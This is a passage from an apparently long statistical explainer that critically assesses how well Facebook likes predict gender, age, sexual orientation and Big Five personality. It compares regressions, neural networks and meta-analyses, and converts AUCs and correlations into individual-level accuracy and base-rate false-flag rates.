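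Omelianenko, the research director of the company NewGround, tried neural networks on the tutorial data and published the code. The simplest network has a layer of 512 units between the SVD dimensions and the predictions. Each unit calculates its own weighted sum of the dimensions and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The network's predictions are weighted sums of these outputs. Because a unit can output zero for some users and not for others, a dimension's effect can vary between users.

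Omelianenko fitted a separate regression for each attribute, but used one network to predict all eight attributes at once. The deeper networks in the table have two or three layers of units. The scores are AUCs for gender and political views, and correlations for the rest.

| | Regression, 50 dimensions | Small network, 50 | Small network, 128 | Two layers, 256 | Three layers, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
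| Gender | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Age | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Political views | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Openness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Extraversion | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

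The small network predicted gender as well as the regression did, and personality slightly better. With 128 dimensions, the score for openness rose from 0.44 to 0.51 and the score for agreeableness from 0.24 to 0.28. Part of that gain came from the extra dimensions, because the network scored only 0.47 and 0.25 with the same 50 dimensions as the regression.

The network's only large improvement was in predicting age, from 0.61 to 0.85, using the same 50 dimensions. Omelianenko reports 17 network configurations, and even the worst scored 0.74 for age, so luck in choosing the settings cannot explain the gap.

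### What a straight line could miss about age

In a linear regression, every additional like of the same kind moves the prediction by the same amount. Suppose that liking a parenting page adds two years to a starting age of 24. Someone who likes five such pages gets a predicted age of 34, which is reasonable. Someone who likes 25 of them gets 74, although the extra pages are only more evidence that the person is a parent in their thirties. Fitting will reduce the weight to avoid such large errors, and the predicted age for someone with five likes will then be too low. Users differ greatly in how many pages they like, so this could matter a good deal. A neural network can learn to stop adding years after the first few likes.

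Regressions also have difficulty with combinations of likes. Someone who likes cartoons and a high school's page is probably a teenager, while someone who likes cartoons and a page about toddlers is probably a parent. A regression can only add up the separate effects of the three pages, unless the researcher adds columns for the combinations.

Likes may also change much more between ages 15 and 20 than between 45 and 50, but a linear regression treats both as a gap of five years. Predicting the logarithm of age, or adding squared terms, might capture some of this difference without a neural network. Omelianenko tried neither, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a network.

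The regression he used for comparison was also weaker than it could have been. In 2013, Kosinski and colleagues reached 0.75 for age with plain linear regression on 100 dimensions. Their sample was different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a network's advantage over a good linear model may be closer to 0.10 than to 0.24.

### What Omelianenko's comparison leaves open

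The networks' gains in predicting personality are too small to be certain. Omelianenko chose the number of dimensions and the training settings by their accuracy on the validation data, the first fault described above, and tried more settings for the networks than for the regressions. The small network's openness score was 0.51 with 128 dimensions but 0.45 with 512, so changing the number of dimensions affected the score about as much as switching from regression to a network did. Omelianenko reports no repeated runs or margins of error. He describes k-fold cross-validation for the regressions but mentions only a validation set for the networks, so the two kinds of model may not have been scored on the same people.

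Some users had not given their political views, and Omelianenko filled the gaps with statistical estimates before fitting any models. The scores for political views therefore partly measure how well a model predicts those estimates, which may help to explain why they are well below the 0.85 in the 2013 study.

In the table, the deep network with three layers and 128 dimensions scored 0.84 for age but only 0.14 for openness, and its 0.55 for gender was close to guessing. These weak scores don't show that deep networks are unsuitable for likes. A likely cause is that one network was trained to predict everything at once by minimising squared errors. Errors in age, measured in years, are far larger numbers than errors in gender, coded as 0 or 1, so the training may have improved age predictions at the expense of the others. Omelianenko suggests building a separate network for each attribute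 but did not test this.

Omelianenko judged the accuracy of even the best network poor for almost all personality traits, and concluded that it was not yet feasible to estimate an individual's psychological profile accurately from Facebook likes alone.

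## Comparing accuracy across gender, age and the five traits

Kosinski and colleagues (2013) and Omelianenko (2017) fitted their regressions in much the same way, so their results are easy to compare, although Omelianenko kept half as many dimensions and had about a third as many people. Marengo and Montag's (2020) meta-analysis of Facebook studies, *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, includes a table with the exact 2013 results for the five traits.

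| Attribute | Measure | 2013 study | Tutorial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | AUC | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Age | r | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Openness | r | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | r | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | r | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | r | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | r | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Accuracy for gender and openness hardly changes between the columns, while the biggest falls are in age and extraversion. Omelianenko's accuracy for extraversion, among other traits, was still rising slowly at 50 dimensions, so the smaller number of dimensions may explain part of its fall. The order of the traits below openness is uncertain in both columns because several are within a few hundredths of each other.

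### AUC and r are different scales

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but a correlation of 0, so the table does not mean that gender is about twice as predictable as openness. Omelianenko makes this mistake easier by reporting every score as a percentage, with 93.65% for gender and 44.02% for openness. The openness figure is a correlation of 0.44, not the percentage of people the model gets right.

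A rough conversion puts gender and age on the same footing. Assume that the model's scores for men and for women each follow a bell curve with the same spread. An AUC of 0.93 then means that the two averages are d = 2.09 standard deviations apart. With p as the share of women, the correlation between score and gender is

r = d / √(d² + 1 / (p(1 − p)))

In the 2013 sample p was 0.62, which gives a correlation of 2.09 / √(4.36 + 4.24), or about 0.71, for gender. Gender was therefore about as predictable as age (0.75) in 2013, and both were much more predictable than any personality trait.

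A percentage is hard to use without a named measure. In their abstract, Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that their model distinguishes emotionally stable from unstable people "in 81% of situations", but their results section contains no such test. If they had split everyone at the middle of the scale, reaching 81% would require a correlation above 0.6, twice the usual correlation for neuroticism, whether the 81% was an AUC or a share of correct labels. Comparing only the most and least stable people would make 81% easier to reach but leave out everyone in between.

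### Why some attributes are easier

Likes predict an attribute accurately mainly when people who differ on it like different pages. Omelianenko plotted the correlation between each of the 50 dimensions and each attribute, and gender, age and political views were related to the most dimensions. Much of what a person likes gives evidence of their gender, so a model can find some in almost anyone's list.

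The 2013 results for sexual orientation support the same conclusion. Kosinski and colleagues took men's and women's orientation from the same profile field, yet the AUC was 0.88 for men and 0.75 for women. They suggest that gay and straight men may differ more in their online behaviour than gay and straight women do.

Knowing the attribute exactly also helps, but it isn't sufficient. Facebook counts a user's friends without error, yet the model's predictions of friend network size had a correlation of only 0.47 with the actual values. The correlation was 0.52 for network density, meaning how many of a user's friends are friends with each other. Both are lower than the correlation for age, which is also taken from the profile. Presumably people with 100 friends and people with 400 like fairly similar things.

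Openness is probably the trait predicted most accurately because it is partly a matter of taste. People high in openness tend to seek out unusual music, books and ideas, which have Facebook pages they can like. Conscientious people finish their work and keep their appointments, which is hard to infer from the bands and brands they like. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found the smallest prediction error for openness, though this may only be because most people's openness scores are close together.

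Attributes that change over time are harder to predict. The AUCs for relationship status and for smoking, drinking and drug use were between 0.65 and 0.73, and Kosinski and colleagues attribute the low figure for relationship status to how often it changes. A user may have liked most of their pages while single and filled in the profile after meeting someone. The lowest correlation in the study, 0.17, was for satisfaction with life. The questionnaire measures the day's mood as well as long-term happiness, whereas likes accumulate over a long period and can reflect only long-term happiness.

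### How much of openness can likes recover?

The personality questionnaire is also noisy, which limits how accurate any model can appear. Its test–retest reliability is only 0.50 for openness.

Suppose that each score is the sum of a stable trait and some noise, and that the noise is unrelated to the trait and different at each sitting. Two sittings then have only the trait in common, and their correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. For openness this share is 0.50. A single score correlates with the trait itself at the square root of that share:

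√0.50 = 0.71

So a model that knew everyone's stable openness perfectly would still correlate at only 0.71 with their questionnaire scores. If the noise is also unrelated to what people like, the correlation that the researchers observe is the model's correlation with the stable trait multiplied by 0.71. Dividing gives the latter:

0.43 / 0.71 = 0.61

Likes therefore have a correlation of about 0.61 with stable openness. They account for 37% of its variation, compared with 50% for one sitting of the questionnaire. Kosinski and colleagues conclude that for openness a user's likes are "roughly as informative" as the test score. These figures support that conclusion, but only for the test they used.

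That test had four statements on openness. A longer questionnaire is more reliable because noise in individual answers averages out. The standard formula for this, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of a questionnaire k times as long:

new reliability = k × old / (1 + (k − 1) × old)

If openness were measured with 20 statements instead of four, k would be 5 and the questionnaire's reliability would rise from 0.50 to 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. The correlation between the likes and the questionnaire would rise from 0.43 to 0.61 × √0.83, or about 0.56. The model's correlation would then be 0.27 below the questionnaire's reliability, instead of 0.07 below it.

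According to the formula, a questionnaire 0.59 times as long as the original, or between two and three statements, would measure openness about as well as a user's likes do.

For the other four traits, Kosinski and colleagues report that accuracy was roughly half the test–retest reliability. Extraversion was predicted at 0.40, which implies a reliability of about 0.8. The ceiling on prediction accuracy is then 0.89, and the likes correlate at about 0.45 with the stable trait. A trait predicted at 0.30 would have a reliability of about 0.6, a ceiling of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.39 with the stable trait. For each of these four traits, the likes are less informative than one question on a personality test. Noise in the labels can't explain why openness is easier to predict, because its labels are the noisiest of the five, and correcting for noise widens its lead.

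Dividing by the ceiling overstates the model's accuracy if the likes partly predict the noise in people's answers. This could happen if a bad month leads someone both to like gloomy pages and to rate themselves as anxious. The method also treats any real change in personality between the two sittings as noise. The corrected figure estimates how well the predictions would correlate with noise-free scores, which nobody can observe. The correlation between the 2013 predictions and people's actual answers is 0.43.

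### More likes, with diminishing returns

Kosinski and colleagues tested their model on random subsets of likes from 500 heavy users, and it did better than guessing with a single like per user. Its predictions of gender, age and openness became more accurate as the researchers added likes, but each addition helped less than the one before.

The formula for questionnaires explains this pattern, because a like resembles a very weak questionnaire statement. If all likes were equally informative and their noise was independent, accuracy after n likes would be

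r = ceiling × √(n / (n + k))

where k is the number of likes at which the model explains half of the variation it could ever explain. Take an invented trait with a ceiling of 0.5 and a k of 30. One like gives a correlation of 0.09, and ten likes give 0.25. A hundred likes give 0.44, after which another 200 add only 0.04. Real likes are less tidy than this. Someone's tenth country singer adds little to the first nine, so returns fall off faster for people with narrow tastes.

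The ceiling in the formula comes from the limits of likes, not from the questionnaire. Even an endless list of likes would not reveal the parts of a personality that are unrelated to which pages someone likes.

### Does a computer judge personality better than a friend?

The best-known claim about accuracy and the number of likes comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, by Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell. Volunteers rated their own personalities, their Facebook friends rated them too, and a model predicted the self-ratings from the volunteers' likes. Averaged across the five traits, the model's predictions correlated with the self-ratings at 0.56, and the friends' ratings did so at 0.49.

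According to the University of Cambridge, the model needed ten likes to predict a person's personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. Stanford University (2015) reported that only a spouse came close to matching the model.

The study's volunteers had about 227 likes on average, a figure Cambridge gave for the average Facebook user. With that many likes, the model would be more accurate than most people's families. But the median in the untrimmed tutorial data was only 22 likes. By the study's thresholds, the model would judge the typical person in that data more accurately than a colleague would, but less accurately than a friend.

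The correlation of 0.56 is probably corrected for measurement error. Marengo and Montag list the study's results by trait as 0.51 for openness, 0.45 for extraversion, 0.42 for conscientiousness, 0.40 for neuroticism and 0.38 for agreeableness, which average 0.43. They list a sample of 1,919 people, far fewer than the 86,220 who took part, so a difference between the two groups might explain some of the gap between 0.43 and 0.56. A correction would explain it more naturally, but it would have to be large. If each trait had 20 statements and a reliability of about 0.83, correcting for noise in the questionnaire would raise 0.43 only to 0.47. To reach 0.56, the researchers would also have to correct for noise in the model's predictions, and that noise would still affect anyone using the predictions.

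If the raw figure for 2015 is 0.43, the improvement on the 2013 average of 0.34 is much smaller than it first appears.

Ryne Sherman, a psychologist who reviewed the paper before publication, raised three objections in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* Hogan sells personality tests to employers, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but readers can check the objections against the numbers.

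Sherman's first objection is that the computer is only slightly more accurate than friends. He writes that if you rate yourself above average on a trait, your friends will guess so 74.5% of the time and the computer 78% of the time. He gets these percentages by adding half the correlation to 50%, a common shortcut that is exact only for scores with two equally common values. For bell-shaped scores the figures are about 66% and 69%, a slightly smaller gap, which slightly strengthens his point.

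He also points out that friends and likes predict largely different parts of a self-rating. Friends' ratings still correlated with self-ratings at 0.42 after controlling for the computer's predictions, and the computer's predictions correlated with self-ratings at 0.38 after controlling for friends' ratings.

These two figures are inconsistent with the headline result. When two judges predict the same self-rating, the one with the higher correlation must also have the higher correlation after controlling for the other. The computer has the higher correlation in the headline result, 0.56 to 0.49, but friends are ahead after the control, 0.42 to 0.38. Averaging over five traits could cause small exceptions to this rule, though hardly enough to reverse a gap of that size. The second pair must come from different correlations, perhaps uncorrected ones or ones from a smaller group, in which friends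 did slightly better than the computer.

Sherman's last objection is that people click "like" themselves, so the study links their own reports of what they enjoy with their own reports of their personality. He is right that this favours the computer, because likes and self-ratings both reflect how people see and present themselves, while a friend's rating comes from outside. Friends also used a less precise questionnaire. According to Stanford University, they rated the volunteers on ten statements, while the volunteers rated themselves on 100.

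Youyou and colleagues anticipated part of this problem by testing the judgments against other facts about the volunteers. The computer's personality scores predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores. This is the strongest evidence in the computer's favour because it does not use self-ratings as the standard. But a score built from likes can reflect more than personality. Someone who follows conservative politicians will get a personality score that partly reflects those likes, and it may predict political attitudes for that reason alone. They also found that computer models agreed with each other more than human judges did, but two models built in the same way from the same kind of data would be expected to agree, including where both are wrong.

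Sherman wanted to see whether likes predict a person's reputation (how other people see them) and job performance. He read the study's data as showing only a weak link between likes and reputation, and he knew of no research on whether likes predict job performance.

### What the pooled studies show

Results vary considerably between studies, even when they use the same data. Marengo and Montag list four studies that predicted personality from myPersonality likes alone, with correlations ranging from 0.30 to 0.51 for openness and from 0.17 to 0.38 for agreeableness. Among studies with fewer than 600 users, using any kind of Facebook data, results for openness ranged from −0.35 to 0.77, so a single small study is very weak evidence of accuracy.

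Marengo and Montag found an average correlation of 0.34 across 23 studies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.43. Correlations were highest for extraversion (0.39) and openness (0.38), followed by conscientiousness (0.34), neuroticism (0.33) and agreeableness (0.28). Only the differences between agreeableness and the top two traits were statistically significant. Marengo and Montag judged the correlations too weak for assessing individuals, and noted that two short Big Five questionnaires typically correlate with each other at about 0.75.

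The average across the studies is probably somewhat high, because it includes only the best result for each trait when a study tested several models, and some of those results were best partly by luck. The studies also aren't independent. Of the 23, 17 used data from myPersonality, so agreement among them shows that different researchers can get similar results from the same volunteers.

Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, pooled 534 results from 42 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30. This is the best single estimate because it covers more studies than Marengo and Montag's and includes about 13 results per study on average, while they kept at most one per trait. It also includes data from other platforms and from smartphones, but that does not make it too low for Facebook, since Hinds and Joinson found that Facebook data was among the sources that lowered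 accuracy.

In a separate set of meta-analyses, Hinds and Joinson compared human judges' ratings with self-ratings for 24,124 people in 30 samples. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. Even the lowest of these was higher than the computers' average, the opposite of the 2015 headline. The two groups of studies used different people and methods, so the comparison is indirect. Still, the two averages draw on 72 studies or samples in total and deserve more weight than one comparison whose figures don't quite fit together. Openness was the easiest trait for people to judge too, which suggests that it shows in more than Facebook likes.

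The newest estimate is lower. In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) concluded that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22, while a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 9%. One reason to prefer the figure of 0.30 is that the meta-analysis covers experiments with tailored messages as well as studies of prediction.

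Perla and colleagues found that reported accuracy depended mainly on how rigorously researchers designed and tested their models, and less on the type of model or data. Marengo and Montag had found no significant difference between studies with and without cross-validation, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. They also recorded only whether a study tested its model on separate people, so a study that let its test users influence the choice of pages would still have counted as validated. Allowing for such faults, it is reasonable to expect an average correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 from a new model trained on likes, and probably a somewhat higher one for openness.

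## Working out what a score says about one person

An AUC or a correlation measures how well a model predicts across thousands of people. To judge a prediction about one user, a reader needs other numbers, such as the chance that a label is right or the likely error in years. Papers rarely include individual predictions, so calculating these numbers from a published AUC or correlation requires an assumption about how people's scores are distributed.

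The percentages below rely on the usual assumption of normal distributions, or bell curves. For gender, this means that the model's scores for men and for women form two bell curves of the same width. For age and personality, it means that predicted and actual values both follow bell curves and that the errors are about as large at both ends of the scale. Facebook users fit neither description exactly, so the percentages are approximations.

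### Gender: 93% of pairs, 85% of people

Height shows why an AUC of 0.93 does not mean that 93% of labels are right. *CL* (Wuensch, 2015), a short statistics lesson, gives average heights of 69.7 inches for young American men and 64.3 for young American women. A randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time. But the best rule for guessing one person's sex from height alone is right only 84% of the time. That rule is to guess "man" above about 67 inches, halfway between the averages. It mislabels a 68-inch woman, although she would still be the shorter of the two if paired with a 70-inch man.

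The gender predictions from likes are almost exactly as good as this. The conversion has three steps:

1. Find how far apart the two groups are. The distance is d = √2 × z, where z is the point on a standard bell curve with 93% of the area below it. That gives 1.414 × 1.476, or 2.09 standard deviations. The formula is Ruscio's (2008), as given in *Calculate Cohen's d from AUC*.
2. Put the cut-off halfway, so that each group's average is 1.04 standard deviations from it.
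3. Look up how much of a bell curve lies on the correct side of such a cut-off. The answer is 85%.

Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the model would mislabel about 300 of them. In the 2013 sample, where 62% of the users were women, moving the cut-off to favour "female" would raise the share of correct labels to 86%, compared with 62% for labelling everyone female.

The same steps work for the other two-class attributes that Kosinski and colleagues predicted. *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005) has a table for converting between AUC, d and r.

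| Attribute | AUC | Correct labels, with equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 0.95 | 88% |
| Male or female | 0.93 | 85% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 0.88 | 80% |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 77% |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 74% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 0.75 | 68% |
| Parents together or separated | 0.60 | 57% |

Kosinski and colleagues write that likes allow "nearly perfect classification" by ethnic origin and gender, which is a generous description of 88% and 85% accuracy. The table's figures are also for groups of equal size, which is unrealistic for several rows. Among users with a known religion, 90% were Christian, so calling them all Christian without looking at their likes would be more accurate than the 74% in the table.

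Accuracy averages 85% but differs widely between users. Under the bell-curve assumption, about 36% of people would get a probability of at least 95% in favour of one gender, and their labels would be right about 98% of the time. Another 24% would get a probability between 25% and 75%, and their labels would be right only 63% of the time. A particular user's probability is therefore a better guide than the average, provided the probabilities have proved reliable for people whose data was not used to fit the model.

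### Age: a typical error of 6.6 years

The 2013 volunteers had an average age of 25.6 and a standard deviation of 10 years. With no other information, the best guess for everyone would be 25.6, and the typical error would be 10 years. A model whose predictions correlate with age at r reduces the error to

typical error = 10 × √(1 − r²) = 10 × √(1 − 0.75²) = 6.6 years

Typical error here means the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, two-thirds of users are within 6.6 years of their predicted age and one in 20 is more than 13 years away. A user with a predicted age of 30 is therefore probably between 23 and 37.

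When ages predicted from likes have a correlation of 0.75 with people's actual ages, the typical error is only about a third smaller than if you guessed the average age for everyone. The likes account for 56% of the variation in age, which sounds like a bigger improvement because variation is measured in squared years.

The model also tends to overestimate the ages of young users and underestimate those of older users. Least-squares fitting pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, so the predicted ages have a standard deviation of only 7.5 years. On average, a user of 46 would get a predicted age of about 37, and a user of 16 would get about 20. The model errs most consistently at the ages that would matter to a parent worried about a teenager or a company trying to reach people over 40.

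The users' ages fit a bell curve badly. A bell curve with this average and spread would put a tenth of them below 13, Facebook's minimum age. The actual ages cluster in the late teens and twenties, with a long tail of older people. The figure of 6.6 years does not depend on the shape of the distribution, but the two-thirds range does, and it is probably too wide for younger users and too narrow for older ones.

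### Personality: which side of the average?

A personality score has no natural unit like the year, so an error of 0.6 on a questionnaire scale means little to most people. A simpler question is how often the model puts someone on the correct side of the average. If the prediction is above average, the chance that the person's questionnaire score is above average too is

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

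The formula comes from geometry. A trait score can be treated as the weighted sum of two independent, normally distributed parts. The prediction has weight r, and everything the likes miss has weight √(1 − r²). If each person is plotted as a dot, with the prediction on the horizontal axis and the missing part on the vertical axis, the dots form a cloud that looks the same from every direction. People with above-average predictions fill the right half, which spans 180 degrees.

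Among the people predicted to be above average, all those in the upper right quarter really are, because both parts of their score are positive. So are some people just below the horizontal line, whose missing part is negative but too small to cancel the prediction. They fill a wedge whose angle has a sine of r. At a correlation of 0.30, the wedge is 17.5 degrees. Adding the quarter's 90 degrees gives 107.5 of the 180 degrees that cover everyone predicted to be above average, so about 60% of them really are.

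Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, apply this effect size to the heights of fathers and sons. These correlate at 0.40, so a man whose father is taller than average has a 63% chance of being taller than average himself. The paper also shows that the method works for a regression's predictions, such as those made from likes. In 2013, extraversion predicted from likes correlated at 0.40 with measured extraversion, so likes predict a person's extraversion about as well as a father's height predicts his son's.

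| Correlation | Example | Correct side of the average | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Newest pooled estimate for personality | 57% | 2% |
| 0.30 | Agreeableness, 2013 | 60% | 5% |
| 0.40 | Extraversion, 2013 | 63% | 8% |
| 0.43 | Openness, 2013 | 64% | 10% |
| 0.56 | Average of five traits, 2015 | 69% | 17% |
| 0.75 | Age, 2013 | 77% | 34% |

The 2013 model's predictions of agreeableness would be right for 60 people in every hundred, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The last column uses the same formula as for age.

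Suppose a user's predicted agreeableness is higher than that of 84% of other users. If predicted and actual scores have a correlation of 0.30, the best guess is that this person's actual score is at about the 62nd percentile. There is a two-thirds chance that it lies between the 26th and 90th percentiles, so the person could be rather disagreeable or unusually kind.

Predicted scores identify people at the extremes better than people near the middle. In *What the Correlation Coefficient Really Tells Us About the Individual*, Gardner and Neufeld calculated how often a person's predicted and actual scores fall in the same tenth of the population. At a correlation of 0.30, a person in the top tenth of predictions has a 22% chance of being in the top tenth of actual scores, compared with 10% by luck. At 0.50, the chance is 32%. For people near the middle, predictions at a correlation of 0.30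 find the correct tenth no more often than luck would. Gardner and Neufeld concluded that raising a correlation from 0.10 to 0.50 hardly helps to place anyone in the middle 80% of the population.

Extreme predictions are more accurate about whether someone is above or below average. By the same method, at a correlation of 0.30, a person whose predicted agreeableness is in the top tenth has about a 71% chance of being above average. About three in ten of the people the model ranks as most agreeable are therefore below average.

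All these figures compare predictions with questionnaire scores, which are themselves noisy. For openness, correcting for that noise raised the correlation from 0.43 to about 0.61, which raises the chance of placing a person on the correct side of the average from 64% to 71%. The correction does little for the other traits. For one with a correlation of 0.30, the chance rises from 60% to about 63%.

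### Why the quoted percentages are higher

Many articles turn correlations into larger percentages than these. For example, Sherman, writing for Hogan Assessments, added half of a 0.56 correlation to 50% to get 78%.

This shortcut is the binomial effect size display, which Rosenthal and Rubin (1982) introduced in *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect*. They wanted to show that modest correlations can matter. The average effect of psychotherapy was a correlation of 0.32, which critics could dismiss as "only 10% of the variance". In their display, the same effect becomes an increase in the success rate from 34% to 66%.

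If 100 patients get therapy and 66 recover, while another 100 get none and 34 recover, the correlation between therapy and recovery is exactly the difference between the two recovery rates, 0.32. The rates lie 16 points on either side of 50%. The correlation equals the difference here because both variables take only two values and each value occurs 100 times.

Personality scores take many values. Sorting people into "above average" and "below average" discards how far above or below they are, which lowers the correlation from 0.56 between full scores to 0.38 between the two-way labels. Adding half of 0.38, or 19 points, to 50% gives 69%, which agrees with the geometry. So the shortcut works on personality data only with the lower correlation, and people who quote 78% have used the higher one. Gardner and Neufeld make this point in a footnote, noting that a medium effect of 0.30 in the display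 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.50.

Thompson and Schumacker (1997) were harsher, concluding that the display suits only tables with two rows and two columns, and that it "dramatically distorts" effects when success rates are not close to 50%.

For small correlations, the shortcut overstates the improvement over guessing by a little more than 50%. At a correlation of 0.30, it gives 65%, but the better figure is 60%. If the raw correlation in the 2015 study was closer to 0.43 than to 0.56, the 78% is even further off, and the better figure is about 64%.

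### Rare attributes: most flags are wrong

The gender calculation was simple because the two groups were the same size. When few people have an attribute, even a good model is wrong about most of the people it flags. In the 2013 results for sexual orientation, for example, the AUC for men was 0.88, and 4.3% of the men were gay according to the researchers' labels.

An AUC of 0.88 puts the two groups 1.66 standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of the gay men, the cut-off has to be 0.84 standard deviations below their average, which is 0.82 above the average for straight men. About 20.6% of straight men score higher than that. In a group of 10,000 men the numbers are:

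- 430 are gay, and the model flags 344 of them.
- 9,570 are straight, and the model flags 1,972 of them.
- Of the 2,316 flagged men, 344 are gay, or 15%.

The other 85% of the flags are wrong. If half the men were gay, about 80% of the flags from the same model with the same cut-off would be right. The AUC would be 0.88 in both cases, because it ignores how many men there are in each group. Smithson lists this insensitivity to base rates among the measure's properties in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*. It is convenient for comparing models, but it means the AUC alone can't be used to judge whether a flag is likely to be right.

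A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms and misses more people:

| Share of gay men caught | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 344 | 1,972 | 85% |
| 50% | 215 | 462 | 68% |
| 20% | 86 | 59 | 41% |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where real scores are most likely to differ from the curve.

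Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, make the general argument with a formula. Let p be the share of people who have the attribute, α the share of them that the model flags, and β the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Then

share of flags that are right = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β))

If 4% of people are gay, a model that correctly classified 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people would be right about only 27% of those it flagged as gay. The model in the example above leaves 79% of straight men unflagged, but it would have to leave about 96% unflagged for more than half of its flags to be right.

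They were criticizing two studies that predicted sexual orientation from photographs of faces, one of them by Kosinski and Yilun Wang. In *Author Note*, an online reply to critics of that study, Kosinski and Wang accept the arithmetic but object to using it to dismiss the findings. They give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, ranked by a model with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay, compared with an expected seven in a random 100. Of the top ten, nine are gay.

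Both sides are right, but they measure different things. In the likes example, a flagged man is 3.5 times as likely to be gay as a man picked at random, but is still probably straight. That would be useful to someone with a grudge who only wants a shortlist. Kosinski and Wang also point out that plain accuracy is a bad measure for rare attributes. Calling every man in the 2013 sample straight would be right 95.7% of the time without identifying any gay men, while the model with the 80% cut-off labels only 79% of the men correctly.

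The base rate is uncertain because the 2013 labels came from a profile field. Kosinski and Wang assume that 7% of men are gay. At that rate, 77% of the flags in the first row would be wrong instead of 85%.

### One set of numbers, two verdicts

According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, likes can "automatically and accurately predict" a range of sensitive attributes, including personality traits. Four years later, Omelianenko reported "poor prediction accuracy" for almost all personality traits, although the plain regressions in both papers gave nearly the same correlations for several traits, such as 0.43 and 0.44 for openness.

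Kosinski and colleagues tested whether likes contain information about traits that people consider private. They compared their results with chance, and every correlation was statistically significant. In a sample of 54,373 people, however, even a correlation of 0.015 would be significant, and it would put people on the correct side of the average about 50.5% of the time. The researchers also compared the predictions with the questionnaire's own reliability, which was an easy standard to approach for openness.

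Omelianenko wanted to profile individual internet users accurately enough for practical use, and he judged that only his regression for gender met that standard. A model that places 60% or 64% of people on the correct side of the average is not accurate enough to profile any one of them.

Facebook likes carry a real signal about personality, but it is too weak to describe an individual. It can still be useful to someone who deals with large groups and does not care which members the model gets wrong.

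Convention also affects how impressive a correlation seems. Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.30 medium and one of 0.50 large, and Gardner and Neufeld cite the view that 0.50 is the practical upper limit for prediction. A psychologist can therefore find 0.43 impressive, even though it cuts the typical error by a tenth. Rice and Harris urged researchers to report effect sizes as numbers without verbal labels. Few readers would have called the model accurate if the 2013 abstract had said that it put 64% of people on the correct side of the average for openness and about 60% for three other traits.

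### What to ask of a reported accuracy

- Is the figure an AUC, a correlation or a share of correct labels? If an article gives a percentage without saying, it may be an AUC or a correlation in disguise.
- How well would a rule do that ignored the likes, by giving everyone the average or the commonest label?
- How common is the attribute among the people the model will score, and was it equally common in the test?
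- Where is the cut-off, and how many people does the model miss or wrongly flag there?
- Is a correlation with a questionnaire the raw one, or have the researchers corrected it for noise?
- Did the people in the test have as many likes as the person in question?

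## Checking whether the results carry over to other people, years and models

Cross-validation tests a model on people who weren't used to fit it, but in the 2013 study those people had used the same app in the same years as the rest of the sample. A model can accurately predict a stranger's traits today only if the links between pages and traits also hold outside that group.

### The volunteers

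Like the 2013 volunteers, the people in other myPersonality samples were young and mostly female. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) analysed the Facebook posts of about 75,000 myPersonality users, whose average age was 23.4 and of whom 62% were women. All these people had wanted to take a personality test, and trimming the data then removes those who rarely click "like".

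A skewed sample can make a model look worse as well as better. The correlation for age, for instance, depends on how much ages vary. Suppose that each extra year of age moves the model's prediction by the same amount, with equal noise at every age. If the standard deviation of ages is u times the 10 years of the 2013 sample, the correlation becomes

r = 0.75u / √(1 − 0.75² + 0.75²u²)

Among students whose ages have a standard deviation of 5 years, half that of the original sample, the correlation between predicted and actual age falls to 0.49. Among adults of all ages, with a standard deviation of perhaps 16 years, the same model would reach 0.88. That figure is optimistic, because the model learned from few people over 50 and probably makes noisier predictions for them.

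A harder problem is that liking the same page can indicate different things about people in different groups. A 20-year-old who likes a rock band from the 1970s may have unusual tastes, while a 60-year-old may have grown up with the music. A linear model gives the page one weight for both, and if most of the volunteers are in their twenties, the weight will suit the 20-year-old.

### Pages fade and habits change

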